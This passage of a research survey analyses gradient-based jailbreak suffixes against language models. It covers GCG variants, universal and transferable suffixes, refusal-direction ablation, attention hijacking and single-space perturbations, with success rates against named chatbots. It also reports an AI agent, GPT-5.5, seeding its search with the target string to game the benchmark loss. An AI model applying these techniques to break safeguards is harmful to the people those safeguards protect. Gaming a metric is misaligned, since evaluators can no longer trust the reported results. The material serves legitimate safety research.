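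Like GBDA, projected gradient descent (PGD) gives the model blends of embeddings, but it adjusts each blend's weights directly instead of computing them with a softmax. The weights must not be negative and must add up to 1. A gradient step usually breaks these conditions, so PGD then moves to the nearest weights that satisfy them. For example, if a step produces the weights 0.9, 0.4 and −0.1 for a three-token vocabulary, the nearest valid weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. This projection removes the third token, whereas GBDA's softmax always leaves every token a little weight. PGD's blends therefore tend towards a few tokens each, which makes the final conversion to actual tokens less damaging.

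Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, took up GBDA's Gumbel-softmax blends again in a method they call Soft-GCG. The blend at position $i$ has the weights

$$\tilde{s}_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\phi_i + g_i}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\phi_i$ holds the adjustable scores, $g_i$ is random noise and $\tau$ is a temperature. Soft-GCG lowers the temperature during the run. Leaving out the noise, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at a temperature of 2. At 0.1, the first token has more than 99.99% of the weight. The search can therefore move freely at the start, and by the end each blend is almost a real token, so little changes when the method replaces it with one.

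Each step needs one gradient calculation instead of hundreds of evaluations. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a run took about 2.5 minutes, compared with 81 minutes for GCG on the same hardware, a reported 33-fold speed-up. Cakar and colleagues also report a higher attack success rate than GCG's and no benefit from finishing with some ordinary GCG steps.

The evidence on success rates is weaker than the evidence on speed. Each configuration in the long runs produced only one suffix, and the judge only checked replies for stock refusal phrases. In another experiment in the same paper, this kind of judge counted 39% of Llama-2's replies to harmful requests as successes when there was no suffix, while two trained classifiers counted none. Soft-GCG also failed completely on Gemma 3 12B, the largest model it was tested on.

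### The place of the tokens

Zou and colleagues put the optimised tokens after the request, and most later work did the same. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) ran GCG with the tokens before the request as well as after it. They used 100 AdvBench requests and had GPT-4 judge the replies. In the last two columns, an attack counts as successful if the same tokens worked in either position.

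| Model | Prefix | Suffix | Optimised as prefix, tried in both places | Optimised as suffix, tried in both places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 10% | 11% | 15% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 45% | 61% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B | 71% | 94% | 80% | 94% |
| Llama-2-7B | 35% | 40% | 36% | 41% |
| Vicuna-7B | 83% | 91% | 99% | 97% |

The more effective position depends on the model. A test that uses only suffixes would make Qwen2.5-7B look more robust than it is, and one that uses only prefixes would do the same for Mistral-7B. Eddoubi and colleagues also argue that testing a single position understates the risk, because trying both raises the ASR. They are right, but some of the increase may come from having a second attempt. A control that tried the same position twice would separate the two effects.

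Adversarial tokens can also go inside the request. Jeong and colleagues inserted five of them at every possible position in 50 requests, one position at a time, and ran a short GCG search on each version against Llama-2-7B-Chat. The best position differed from request to request and was never the end. This is stronger evidence that the best position varies than that the end is especially bad. A 14-token request has 15 possible positions, so if all were equally good, the end would be best for only about three of 50 such requests.

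Testing every gap is too slow to be practical, so Jeong and colleagues' method, SlotGCG, predicts which ones will work well. It puts a probe token in each gap, runs the model once and measures attention, the weight the model gives to one token when it processes another. SlotGCG then puts more of the adversarial tokens in the gaps whose probes get the most attention from the chat-template tokens just before the reply. Jeong and colleagues found that attention at the start of a search usually predicted attention at the end, and they report an ASR 14% higher on average than that of the GCG-based attacks they started from.

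### Readable prompts

GCG's suffixes have high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigns them very low probability, so a simple filter can reject them. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) replaces the gradient with a diffusion language model as the source of candidates. Such a model learns to fill in blanks anywhere in a text, using the words on both sides. For "Please write a ___ about rain for our newsletter", it might propose "poem", "note" or "haiku", all of which keep the sentence readable.

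Greedy Coordinate Diffusion (GCD) starts with a prompt of blanks only. At each step it picks some positions and gets proposed tokens for them. An ordinary chat model cannot process blanks, so GCD quickly fills the remaining ones with a draft. It then scores a sample of the resulting prompts on the model under attack, combining the token-forcing loss with a penalty for high perplexity. It keeps the best new token and discards the draft. The attacker needs the probabilities the model gives to the target text, but no gradients.

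As judged by a trained classifier, GCD had an attack success rate of 85% against Llama-3-8B, 98% against Qwen-2.5-7B and 71% against Llama-3-70B, compared with 0%, 69% and 4% for GCG. A perplexity filter reduced GCG's success rate to 0% on all three models but did not change GCD's.

The gap is large, but the comparison with GCG was not entirely fair. Turbal and colleagues tested 48 requests, limited each attack to one hour and reduced the models' weights to four bits each. GCG's ASR on Llama-3-8B was 0% with four-bit weights but 25% at normal precision. GCD also collected a pool of promising prompts and had other language models choose the best one, while GCG and the other attacks kept their original selection procedures. The researchers report that GCD achieved similar results with a simpler selection method, so selection probably accounts for only part of its lead.

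### Comparing the methods at equal compute

New attacks usually beat GCG in the papers that introduce them, but these papers use different models, judges and budgets, and researchers have more reason to tune their own method than GCG. *Claudini* removes most of these differences. Each method has to find a 15-token input that makes the model produce a string of ten random tokens. The strings have no meaning, so tricks such as getting the model to begin with "Sure" don't help. *Claudini* also removes most parts designed only for overcoming refusals, such as losses that penalise refusal phrases.

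Every method gets $10^{17}$ arithmetic operations per target. For a model with 7 billion weights and a sequence of 25 tokens, this allows roughly 286,000 forward evaluations, a little more than GCG used in Zou and colleagues' comparison. The table gives the token-forcing loss on targets not used to develop or tune the methods.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Average |
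|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG++ | 6.04 | 7.65 | 10.12 | 7.78 | 2.54 | 6.83 |
| PGD | 3.54 | 3.64 | 7.12 | 6.04 | 1.88 | 4.44 |
| GCG | 4.15 | 3.55 | 7.62 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 4.43 |
| Probe sampling | 4.12 | 2.96 | 6.68 | 4.82 | 1.92 | 4.10 |
| MC-GCG | 3.56 | 3.17 | 6.58 | 4.23 | 1.87 | 3.88 |
| MAC | 3.42 | 3.17 | 6.18 | 4.54 | 1.94 | 3.85 |
| I-GCG (Li and colleagues) | 3.69 | 2.44 | 4.04 | 4.89 | 2.05 | 3.43 |
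| GCG, tuned | 3.05 | 2.72 | 5.32 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 3.26 |
| I-GCG, tuned | 3.16 | 2.01 | 2.24 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.51 |
| Best agent-written method | 4.49 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 1.85 |

These losses appear to be averages per token, because a uniform guess over Llama-2's vocabulary would score 10.4 per token and the weakest methods scored between 12 and 15 on that model. If so, GCG's 4.43 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.01, so it usually did not come close to producing the string. Forcing a model to output ten random tokens is much harder than forcing it to output "Sure, here is a haiku about rain".

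Only seven other published entries had a lower (better) average than plain GCG with its default settings. Several later methods did worse, including GCG++ and Faster-GCG, which scored about 11. A method that does poorly on this test may still work well as a jailbreak, since it may rely on features of real requests that random strings lack. SlotGCG also scored about 11, but it normally spreads tokens through a request. This test has no request, so the researchers had to give it random filler text, which used up half of its suffix.

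The gains are also uneven across models, which the averages don't show. I-GCG's average is 1.00 below GCG's, and about 70% of that difference comes from Qwen-2.5-7B. On Gemma-2-2B, I-GCG did slightly worse than GCG.

Tuning mattered as much as many of the new ideas. The researchers used Optuna, a standard program for choosing settings, to run 100 trials per method on Qwen-2.5-7B. This lowered GCG's average from 4.43 to 3.26, below that of I-GCG with its default settings. A carefully tuned new attack could therefore show a clear improvement over untuned GCG even if its new idea did nothing.

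When tuned methods were compared with each other, MC-GCG's lead over GCG shrank from 0.55 to 0.06. MAC's lead fell only from 0.58 to 0.52 and I-GCG's from 1.00 to 0.75, so momentum and the changes to the gradient look like real improvements, at least on this task.

### Methods written by AI agents

Claude Opus 4.6, a language model running as an autonomous coding agent, wrote the best method in the table. It started with the code and results of 33 earlier methods. In each of 100 rounds, it wrote a new search method, ran it on a few random targets and used the resulting loss to decide what to try next. The rounds used Qwen-2.5-7B first, then Llama-2-7B and finally Gemma-7B.

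The average of 1.85 therefore covers three models that the agent had used during development and two that it had not. The improvement extended to Llama-3-8B, one of the new models, where the loss fell from GCG's 3.55 to 0.77. On Llama-2-7B, where the agent had spent 44 rounds, its method had a loss of 4.49, which is no better than plain GCG and clearly worse than tuned GCG. On Gemma-2-2B, the published method ADC had a loss of 0.27 without tuning, lower than that of any method the agent wrote.

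The researchers then tried the agent's methods on a practical task, attacking Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist prompt injection. An attack succeeded if the model output the single word "Hacked" instead of following the user's instruction. On 50 harmless instructions, the best agent-written method succeeded every time, and the best tuned baseline succeeded 82% of the time. The agent had developed the method on random strings and other models, so this is good evidence that it had found a better general optimiser. In a separate test on a model that screens messages for safety, agent-written methods also succeeded more often than the earlier attacks.

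Most of the improvement came from combining known parts. The agent started from ADC, which, like PGD, searches among blends of tokens and gradually restricts them to fewer tokens. It added the gradient rescaling from I-GCG and changed ADC to sum the losses of parallel searches instead of averaging them. With an average, each search takes smaller steps as the number of searches grows, so summing made it possible to adjust the step size and the number of searches separately. Dozens of rounds of tuning followed. ADC alone had an average of 4.47, about the same as GCG, so it was hard to tell from its published form how well it would work in combination.

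The agents did much worse without the library of earlier methods. Given only GCG and an internet connection, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a best loss of 2.12 on the Qwen training targets, compared with 0.12 with the full library. GPT-5.5 reached 6.03, compared with 1.06. In that setting, Claude found probe sampling online and downloaded a small model to use with it, while GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted GCG's settings.

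GPT-5.5 also found a shortcut. Because the suffix was longer than the target string, GPT-5.5 could start the search from a suffix that already contained the target, and the attacked model then only had to repeat it. This gave a loss of 0.04 on new targets, lower than any real search method achieved on that model. On Meta-SecAlign, the shortcut did worse than the best tuned baseline.

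## Why one suffix can work on many requests and on other models

In its basic form, GCG fits one suffix to one request on one model. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) ran it this way 1,200 times against Gemma-2-2B, a small open chat model, and then tried the suffixes on 741 harmful requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. The way the model refuses must therefore have something in common across many requests. Researchers have looked for this common element in the first words of the reply, the model's internal signal for refusal, and the way a suffix interferes with that signal.

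### The first few tokens of the reply

Refusals are very uniform. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful requests, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To test how much depends on these words, they wrote the start of the reply (prefilling) for the base model, which has no safety training. The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests without prefilling, but to 2.1% when its reply had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base version of Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

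A base model has already learned from ordinary text that someone who starts by refusing rarely goes on to help. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by making a few opening words more likely. Qi and colleagues checked whether it does this by comparing the trained model with its base model at each token of a harmful answer. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

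$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Here $p(v)$ is the trained model's probability for the next token $v$ and $q(v)$ is the base model's. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose a base model gives "I" and "Sure" a probability of 0.5 each as the first token, and training changes this to 0.98 and 0.02. The divergence is about 0.60. If training only changes the probabilities of two options for a later token from 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.60 and 0.40, the divergence there is about 0.005.

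For both Llama and Gemma, the trained model diverged from the base model far more in the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the trained model continued it much as the base model would have. As the researchers prefilled more tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate rose quickly from near zero to over 50%.

Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example replies almost never write one that starts to help and then refuses. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, and once nearly all of these open with a refusal, training rarely covers what follows a harmful opening. When they added examples that start harmfully and then refuse, the model became more resistant to several attacks, including adversarial suffixes. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result for a different training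 method. That method suppressed harmful text almost three times as strongly at tokens 20 to 100 of the reply, and the models also resisted prefilling better.

This explains why a search that targets only "Sure, here is" can produce a whole answer. It also partly explains why one suffix works on many requests, because the refusals it has to replace start with nearly the same words every time. It does not explain how a nonsensical string replaces those words, or why one suffix does so for half of all requests and another for hardly any. The suffix also affects more than the opening. When Ben-Tov and colleagues prefilled replies with an agreement, so that the suffix no longer had to produce one, the attack still succeeded more often with a GCG suffix than without.

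### A direction for refusal

A model keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for each token and updates it layer by layer. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a pattern in these numbers that goes with refusing. At each layer, and for each chat-template token between the request and the reply, they averaged the activations over 128 harmful requests and subtracted the average over 128 harmless ones. Each difference gave a candidate direction, and they kept the one that controlled refusal best on a separate set of prompts.

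They then removed that direction from the model's activations. If $\hat{r}$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, and $x$ is a list of activations, the edited activations are

$$x' = x - (\hat{r}\cdot x)\,\hat{r}$$

Suppose each token has only two numbers, with $\hat{r}$ = (0.6, 0.8) and $x$ = (2, 1). The product $\hat{r}\cdot x$ is 2, so the edit subtracts (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along $\hat{r}$. Arditi and colleagues made this edit at every layer and every token in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Before the edit, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Afterward, they refused far fewer. Adding the direction made models refuse more requests, even harmless ones. When asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma-7B declined, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

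To see how an adversarial suffix affects this direction, the team ran each of 128 harmful requests through Qwen-1.8B-Chat three times: alone, with a suffix that worked as a jailbreak, and with a random suffix of the same length. The direction was strongly present at the last token before the reply when there was no suffix or a random one. With the adversarial suffix, its strength fell to about the level seen with harmless requests.

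If requests about fraud, weapons and libel all lead to refusal through the same direction, a suffix that suppresses that direction will work on all of them. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) built an attack on this idea in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*. Their objective, IRIS, adds a loss term that rewards a suffix for deactivating what they call the model's safety feature. An earlier abstract of the work, *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, gives a success rate of over 56% on Llama-3, compared with 2% for ordinary GCG. Such a large gain suggests that suppressing refusal is a cause of the attack's success, not just a side effect.

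Later work has found that refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found clear differences between them. Safety refusals resembled each other more than they resembled refusals given because the model lacks an ability. Yet steering a model along any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. The paper attributes this to a core of internal features shared by all the kinds, alongside features specific to each. The shared core is enough to explain why suffixes generalise. The specific features might be one reason why suffixes rarely generalise to everything, though this work did not test that on suffixes.

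A survey of this research in *Minionese* (2026) describes two more refinements. Wollschläger and colleagues found whole families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, and found that a jailbreak can suppress the refusal direction while leaving the harmfulness direction in place. This may settle a disagreement between earlier studies. One found that suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness, while Arditi and colleagues found refusal heavily suppressed. Both findings can be true if the model still represents the request as harmful but no longer refuses it.

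The direct evidence on suffixes in Arditi and colleagues' study is thin, as they say themselves: one suffix on one small model.

### Attention to the suffix

Arditi and colleagues also looked at how the suffix suppressed the refusal direction. Attention is split among many small units called heads, each of which copies information from some tokens to others. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally copied information from the harmful request, but when the adversarial suffix was added, they copied it from the suffix instead.

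Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale. They focused on the template tokens just before the reply, where the model's assessment of a request seems easiest to find. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) likewise found that the tokens that open the assistant's turn carry a much clearer signal of harmfulness than the tokens in the reply.

Information can pass between tokens only through attention, so the researchers could block one route at a time. In 1,000 successful attacks, they blocked the route from the suffix to these template tokens, and nearly every attack failed. Blocking the suffix's other routes made only some of them fail. Even when the reply already began with an agreement, blocking this route stopped more than 60% of the successful attacks for most suffixes.

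They also did the reverse, pairing 300 failed attacks with successful ones on the same requests and copying the attention outputs at the template tokens from each successful attack into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded, although their prompts had not changed.

To measure how strongly a suffix controls these tokens, Ben-Tov and colleagues split the attention output $Y$ at the last template token into the contributions $Y_i$ of all the tokens it draws on. The suffix's dominance score is

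$$D_{\text{suffix}} = \frac{\big(\sum_{i \in \text{suffix}} Y_i\big)\cdot Y}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}$$

The scores of all the tokens add up to 1. Suppose the request contributes (1, 0), the suffix contributes (3, 1), and nothing else contributes. The total is (4, 1), with a squared length of 17. The suffix scores 13/17, or 0.76, and the request scores 4/17, or 0.24.

GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high on dominance as any other kind of suffix in the comparison, which included random characters, historical facts, formatting instructions and a handwritten jailbreak. Across 350 suffixes, more universal ones also tended to have higher dominance in layer 20, with a rank correlation of 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). This relationship held even among attacks that the model refused, so high dominance is not simply a by-product of compliance.

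A correlation of 0.55 accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the ranks, so something else must also matter. To test the effect of changing attention, the researchers added a term to GCG's loss that rewards attention to the suffix, while still optimising each suffix on a single request. Average universality rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma-2-2B and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 35.1% to 38.6% on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is close to the margin of error. They also weakened the strongest 1% of the connections from the user's message to the template tokens, which reduced the success rate of a set of GCG attacks from 60% to between 9% and 24%, depending on the model.

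The dominance score measures how much a suffix contributes, but not what it contributes. In principle, a suffix could dominate the request and produce a reply about nothing in particular, so explaining why the model complies still requires something like the refusal direction. Ben-Tov and colleagues leave that link to future work. Their most detailed experiments also used a model with only 2 billion weights.

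### Searching for a universal suffix

An attacker does not have to wait for universality to appear by chance. Zou and colleagues searched for it by giving GCG several requests at once. For a suffix $s$, requests $x^{(1)}, x^{(2)}, \dots$ and one or more models $m$, the loss becomes a sum:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \sum_m \sum_j \mathcal{L}_m\big(x^{(j)} \,\Vert\, s\big)$$

The symbol $\Vert$ means that the suffix follows the request. Each request keeps its own target. The search sums the gradients across requests to propose replacements, then sums the losses to choose among them. It limits the length of each gradient before summing so that one request with a very large gradient cannot determine the ranking alone.

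Suppose someone wants one suffix that gets the museum chatbot to answer three requests that have nothing to do with the museum. The losses for two candidates, again invented, are:

| Candidate | Haiku | Packing list | Riddle | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.7 |

GCG would choose A for the haiku alone, because A gives that target a probability of 0.82 and B only 0.41. The universal search chooses B because the riddle's target has a probability of 0.37 under B and only 0.05 under A.

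The search starts with one request and adds the next only when the current suffix works on all the earlier ones. Zou and colleagues found that this gave better results than using every request from the start. Adding a second model is simple if it has the same tokenizer, because the slopes then refer to the same tokens and can be summed. The amount of computation grows with the number of requests and models. With 25 requests, each candidate suffix needs 25 forward evaluations instead of one.

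Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 AdvBench requests and tested it on 100 others. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it succeeded on 88% of the original requests and 84% of the held-out ones. On Vicuna-7B, the rates were 100% and 98%. AutoPrompt, using the same summed losses, succeeded on 35% of the held-out requests for Llama-2.

One shared suffix reached 84% on Llama-2, even though a separate suffix for each request had reached only 56%. Much more computation went into the shared suffix. The harder task may also have helped, since a suffix that has to work on 25 requests cannot rely on a quirk of one target and may have to suppress refusal more generally. However, the result comes from one suffix per model, and the held-out requests were fairly similar to the others. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) point out in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* that 25 of AdvBench's original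 requests contain the word "bomb".

Optimising one suffix over several requests is also not always the best use of computation. Ben-Tov and colleagues compared one suffix optimised on ten requests with ten suffixes optimised on one request each, using the same total computation. They ran this comparison three times per model. At least one of the ten separate suffixes was more universal than the shared one in all three runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B, in two on Llama-3.1-8B and in none on Gemma-2-2B.

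### Transfer to commercial chatbots

For the transfer tests, Zou and colleagues ran the universal search twice on two sizes of Vicuna together, and once on those two models plus two sizes of Guanaco, another open model. They then sent commercial chatbots 388 new requests with the suffixes attached.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
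| Request and "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Ensemble | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The ensemble row is the one people usually quote. It counts a request as a success if any of four suffixes works: the three short ones or the long one made by joining them. For PaLM-2, the researchers also drew eight replies per prompt and accepted any success among them, so one request could have up to 32 tries. (The text of the paper gives slightly different rates for some models, such as 53.6% for GPT-4.)

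The four suffixes seem to have worked on many of the same requests, and some requests were apparently hard for all four. On GPT-4, three of the suffixes succeeded on 34.5%, 29.1% and 24.2% of requests. If their successes had been independent, at least one of these three would have worked on about 65% of requests, but at least one of the four worked on only 46.9%.

Joining the suffixes helped on GPT-3.5 but hurt on GPT-4, which often could not interpret the long prompt and replied with a request for clarification. More optimisation could also hurt transfer. In the run on four models, transfer improved for roughly the first half of the search and then declined, even though the loss on the source models was still falling slightly. The suffix was probably overfitting to peculiarities of Vicuna and Guanaco.

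### Why a suffix might transfer

Zou and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 was so vulnerable because Vicuna's training data included ChatGPT's outputs. A model trained on another model's replies may learn to refuse in a similar way. This is consistent with Claude 2 being less vulnerable, but the commercial models also differed in size, safety training and perhaps filters that outsiders cannot see.

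The three accounts of what happens inside a model do not by themselves predict transfer. Each model learns its own internal coordinates, so a refusal direction taken from one model must be mapped into another's coordinates before it can be used there. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) did this for three pairs of models with different architectures, then removed the mapped direction from the second model's activations. With a direction mapped from Mamba, which does not use attention, to Mistral, 60.0% of attacks on Mistral succeeded, compared with 27.0% for a random control direction. Quite different models therefore seem to represent refusal in related ways, which would make transfer less surprising. However, the experiment edited activations directly, so it does not show that the same string of tokens suppresses both directions.

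*Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) suggests that a string that looks like nonsense to a person may affect a model much as a meaningful sentence would. In experiments with GPT-2, the model's internal representations of the triggers were close to those of their target texts and of other texts with similar content. Another model trained on similar text might process the triggers in a similar way. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and describes transfer between models as an open problem.

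### The dispute over transfer

Meade and colleagues tested how reliably suffixes transfer between models. They used 13 open models and the same groups of source models as Zou and colleagues, and optimised three suffixes for each group. They tested the suffixes on the same 25 requests used in the search, so a suffix only had to work on a new model, not on new requests. They measured how much adding a suffix raised the attack success rate compared with the request alone, averaged over the three suffixes.

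Some suffixes transferred to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B, the average increase was zero. Developers had trained all three with preference alignment, whereas most of the vulnerable models had learned to refuse only by imitating example replies. Suffixes optimised on the preference-trained models did not transfer reliably either, even between the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-Chat.

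Part of this failure arose because some suffixes were weak even on the model they were optimised on. Suffixes optimised on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised the success rate on that model by only 4 points on average, so their failure elsewhere is weak evidence about whether strong suffixes transfer. Meade and colleagues also kept the suffix with the lowest loss from each run, which may not be the one that transfers best, given the decline Zou and colleagues saw late in a search.

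Huang and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that ordinary GCG suffixes optimised on one model and one request are already universal and transferable. In the earlier abstract, the best of 50 suffixes from Llama-2 worked on 92% of requests to that model. Some of the same 50 worked on 86% of requests to Mistral, 56% to Vicuna and 50% to GPT-3.5.

The two sets of results conflict less than their conclusions do. Meade and colleagues averaged over three suffixes, while the earlier abstract from Huang and colleagues gives the best of 50. If one suffix in ten transferred well, three attempts would include a good one 27% of the time, and 50 attempts would almost always include one. Ben-Tov and colleagues found a similar spread in how many requests a single suffix works on for Gemma-2-2B: the average suffix in their comparison worked on 11% of requests, and the strongest in their large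 collection worked on up to 60%. With this much variation, suffixes can look unreliable in an average over a few and universal when only the best of many is reported.

The studies also judged replies differently. Meade and colleagues used Llama-Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful content, while Zou and colleagues searched for refusal phrases, which is less reliable. This difference cannot explain the whole disagreement, because Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4.

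Meade and colleagues claim that GCG rarely finds a transferable suffix in a given run and that a suffix from one source rarely works on most other models. They do not deny that transferable suffixes exist. The journal version of their study, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), replaces "not universal" with the milder "not consistently transferable". That claim is well supported for plain GCG. But inconsistent transfer offers little protection if an attacker can easily try many suffixes, because the attacker needs only one that works.

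A suffix that fails on a new model can still be a useful starting point for attacking it. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, noticed that the first target token is the hardest for GCG to obtain. They first searched for a suffix that produces only that token on one model, then continued the search with the full target on another. Within the usual total of 500 steps, starting from a suffix found on Mistral raised the held-out success rate on Llama-2 from 19.5% to 28.9%. Doing both stages on Llama-2 gave 39.0%, so only part of what the first stage finds carries over between models. When Mistral was the target, starting from another model's suffix made little difference.

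Reported transfer is much higher for newer attacks that target refusal directly than for the attack by Zou and colleagues. *Don't Say No* (Zhou and colleagues, 2024) also suppresses refusals and claims strong transfer to black-box models. Huang and colleagues used IRIS to optimise suffixes on Llama-3 and report success rates on held-out requests of 90% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 76% for GPT-4o and 54% for o1-mini. Their 2025 version adds 66% for o3-mini and 90% for deepseek-reasoner. The last three are reasoning models, so working through a problem in writing before answering did not reliably stop the attack.

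These rates are hard to compare with earlier ones because the abstracts omit which judge was used and how many suffixes each figure is based on. The earlier abstract gave just 22% for GPT-4o, so changes to the attack or the counting method made a large difference on nominally the same model. The newest models listed date from early 2025, and their developers have since released several generations of successors.

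## How one added character can turn a refusal into an answer

A GCG suffix usually has about 20 tokens and takes a long search to find. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a much smaller change with a similar effect. The researchers accidentally added an extra space to the end of Vicuna-7B's prompt during another experiment, and the model began to answer harmful requests that it normally refused. The effect depends on how tokenizers handle spaces.

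### Why a lone space is an unusual token

Few of the spaces in English text become tokens of their own. Before byte-pair encoding learns its merges, the software usually splits the training text at every space and keeps the space attached to the next word. Learned tokens can therefore begin with a space but not end with one, as Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Are you going to finish that?*. The phrase "notes about rain" might become "notes", " about" and " rain". The vocabulary often also contains "rain" without the space. *Say Anything but This* (2026) points out that two such versions of a word have different token numbers and different internal representations.

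Tokenizers treat runs of spaces differently. According to *TokSuite* (2025), some reduce any run to a single space, some give every space its own token, and others have separate tokens for runs of different lengths. In this last group, two spaces can be a single token, unrelated to the token for one space.

A prompt that ends in a space makes the tokenizer split the text in an unusual way. After "The weather today is", a likely next token is " rainy", which includes the leading space. If the user has already typed the space, the tokenizer encodes it as a separate token, and the sensible continuation is "rainy" without a space. That pair of tokens is rare in training data because the tokenizer normally merges the space into the word. *SuperBPE* (2025) illustrates the problem with a vocabulary of A, B and the merged token AB. The tokenizer always encodes A followed by B as AB, so the token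 B never directly follows A in the training data, and the model learns to rule out B after A.

Xu and colleagues call this the partial token problem, and it is why the standard advice is not to end a prompt with a space. When they gave a small Llama 3.2 model the words "natural language processin", the model assigned the missing "g" a probability of only 0.002.

### A space after the chat template

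Lin and colleagues tested 100 AdvBench requests on eight families of open chat models. They put each request into the model's own chat template and added a space after the marker that opens the assistant's reply. They counted a reply as harmful if it contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. The base rate in the table is the share of replies counted as harmful when no space was added.

| Model | Base rate | With the space |
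|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% |
| Guanaco-7B | 36% | 100% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 58% |
| Falcon-7B | 73% | 84% |
| MPT-7B | 15% | 21% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Guanaco-13B | 12% | 93% |
| Vicuna-13B | 1% | 72% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0% | 0% |

The researchers count six of the eight model families as vulnerable, but the evidence is strong for only four. Falcon-7B already failed to refuse 73% of the requests without the added space, so the space explains little of its 84% rate. MPT-7B's six-point increase could easily be due to chance, since the test used only 100 requests.

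An ordinary user can't make this change, because the space goes after the template's closing marker. On Vicuna-7B, the rate stayed at 3% when the space was directly after the user's message, before the message, or at the start of the template. Lin and colleagues therefore present the space as a probe rather than a practical attack. The more likely risk is that an engineer types an extra space by mistake, or that someone tampers with a template in a shared software library.

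The automatic judge, which relied on a list of phrases, was also crude. The researchers read ten outputs from each model and agreed with its label on 74 of the 80. The errors included gibberish replies and refusals in Chinese that the list missed. One of the paper's examples of a successful attack is a fake news story in which the Moon lands on the White House. The rates are therefore better evidence of lost refusals than of serious harm. They also come from English requests to fairly small models, all released by 2024.

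### From a space to a numbered list

To find out why the space worked, Lin and colleagues compared each model's most probable next tokens with and without it. In the affected models, the two lists shared few tokens, whether in the top 5 or the top 100. In Llama-2 and Llama-3, the top 100 were almost the same.

To see what normally follows a lone space, the researchers ran each model's tokenizer on 10,000 samples from C4, a public collection of web text, and sorted the tokens after lone spaces into types. Numbers were the most common type for every tokenizer. Similarly, many models began replies with a number when given the extra space, while none did without it.

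A reply that starts with "1." is usually a list, and helpful answers are often lists. In a public set of 365,184 chatbot replies with the refusals removed, 27% contained "1.". The single added space therefore seems to make the model begin a helpful answer instead of its usual refusal, and the model then continues that answer.

This explanation is plausible, but it does not cover all the results. MPT-7B's next-token list changed about as much as Vicuna's, yet few of its refusals turned into answers, so a large change in the predictions isn't enough. On Vicuna-7B, different punctuation marks gave rates from 7% to 91%, although the replies were more often gibberish than with a space. A double space raised the rate to just 21%. C4 is also only a stand-in for the models' own training data.

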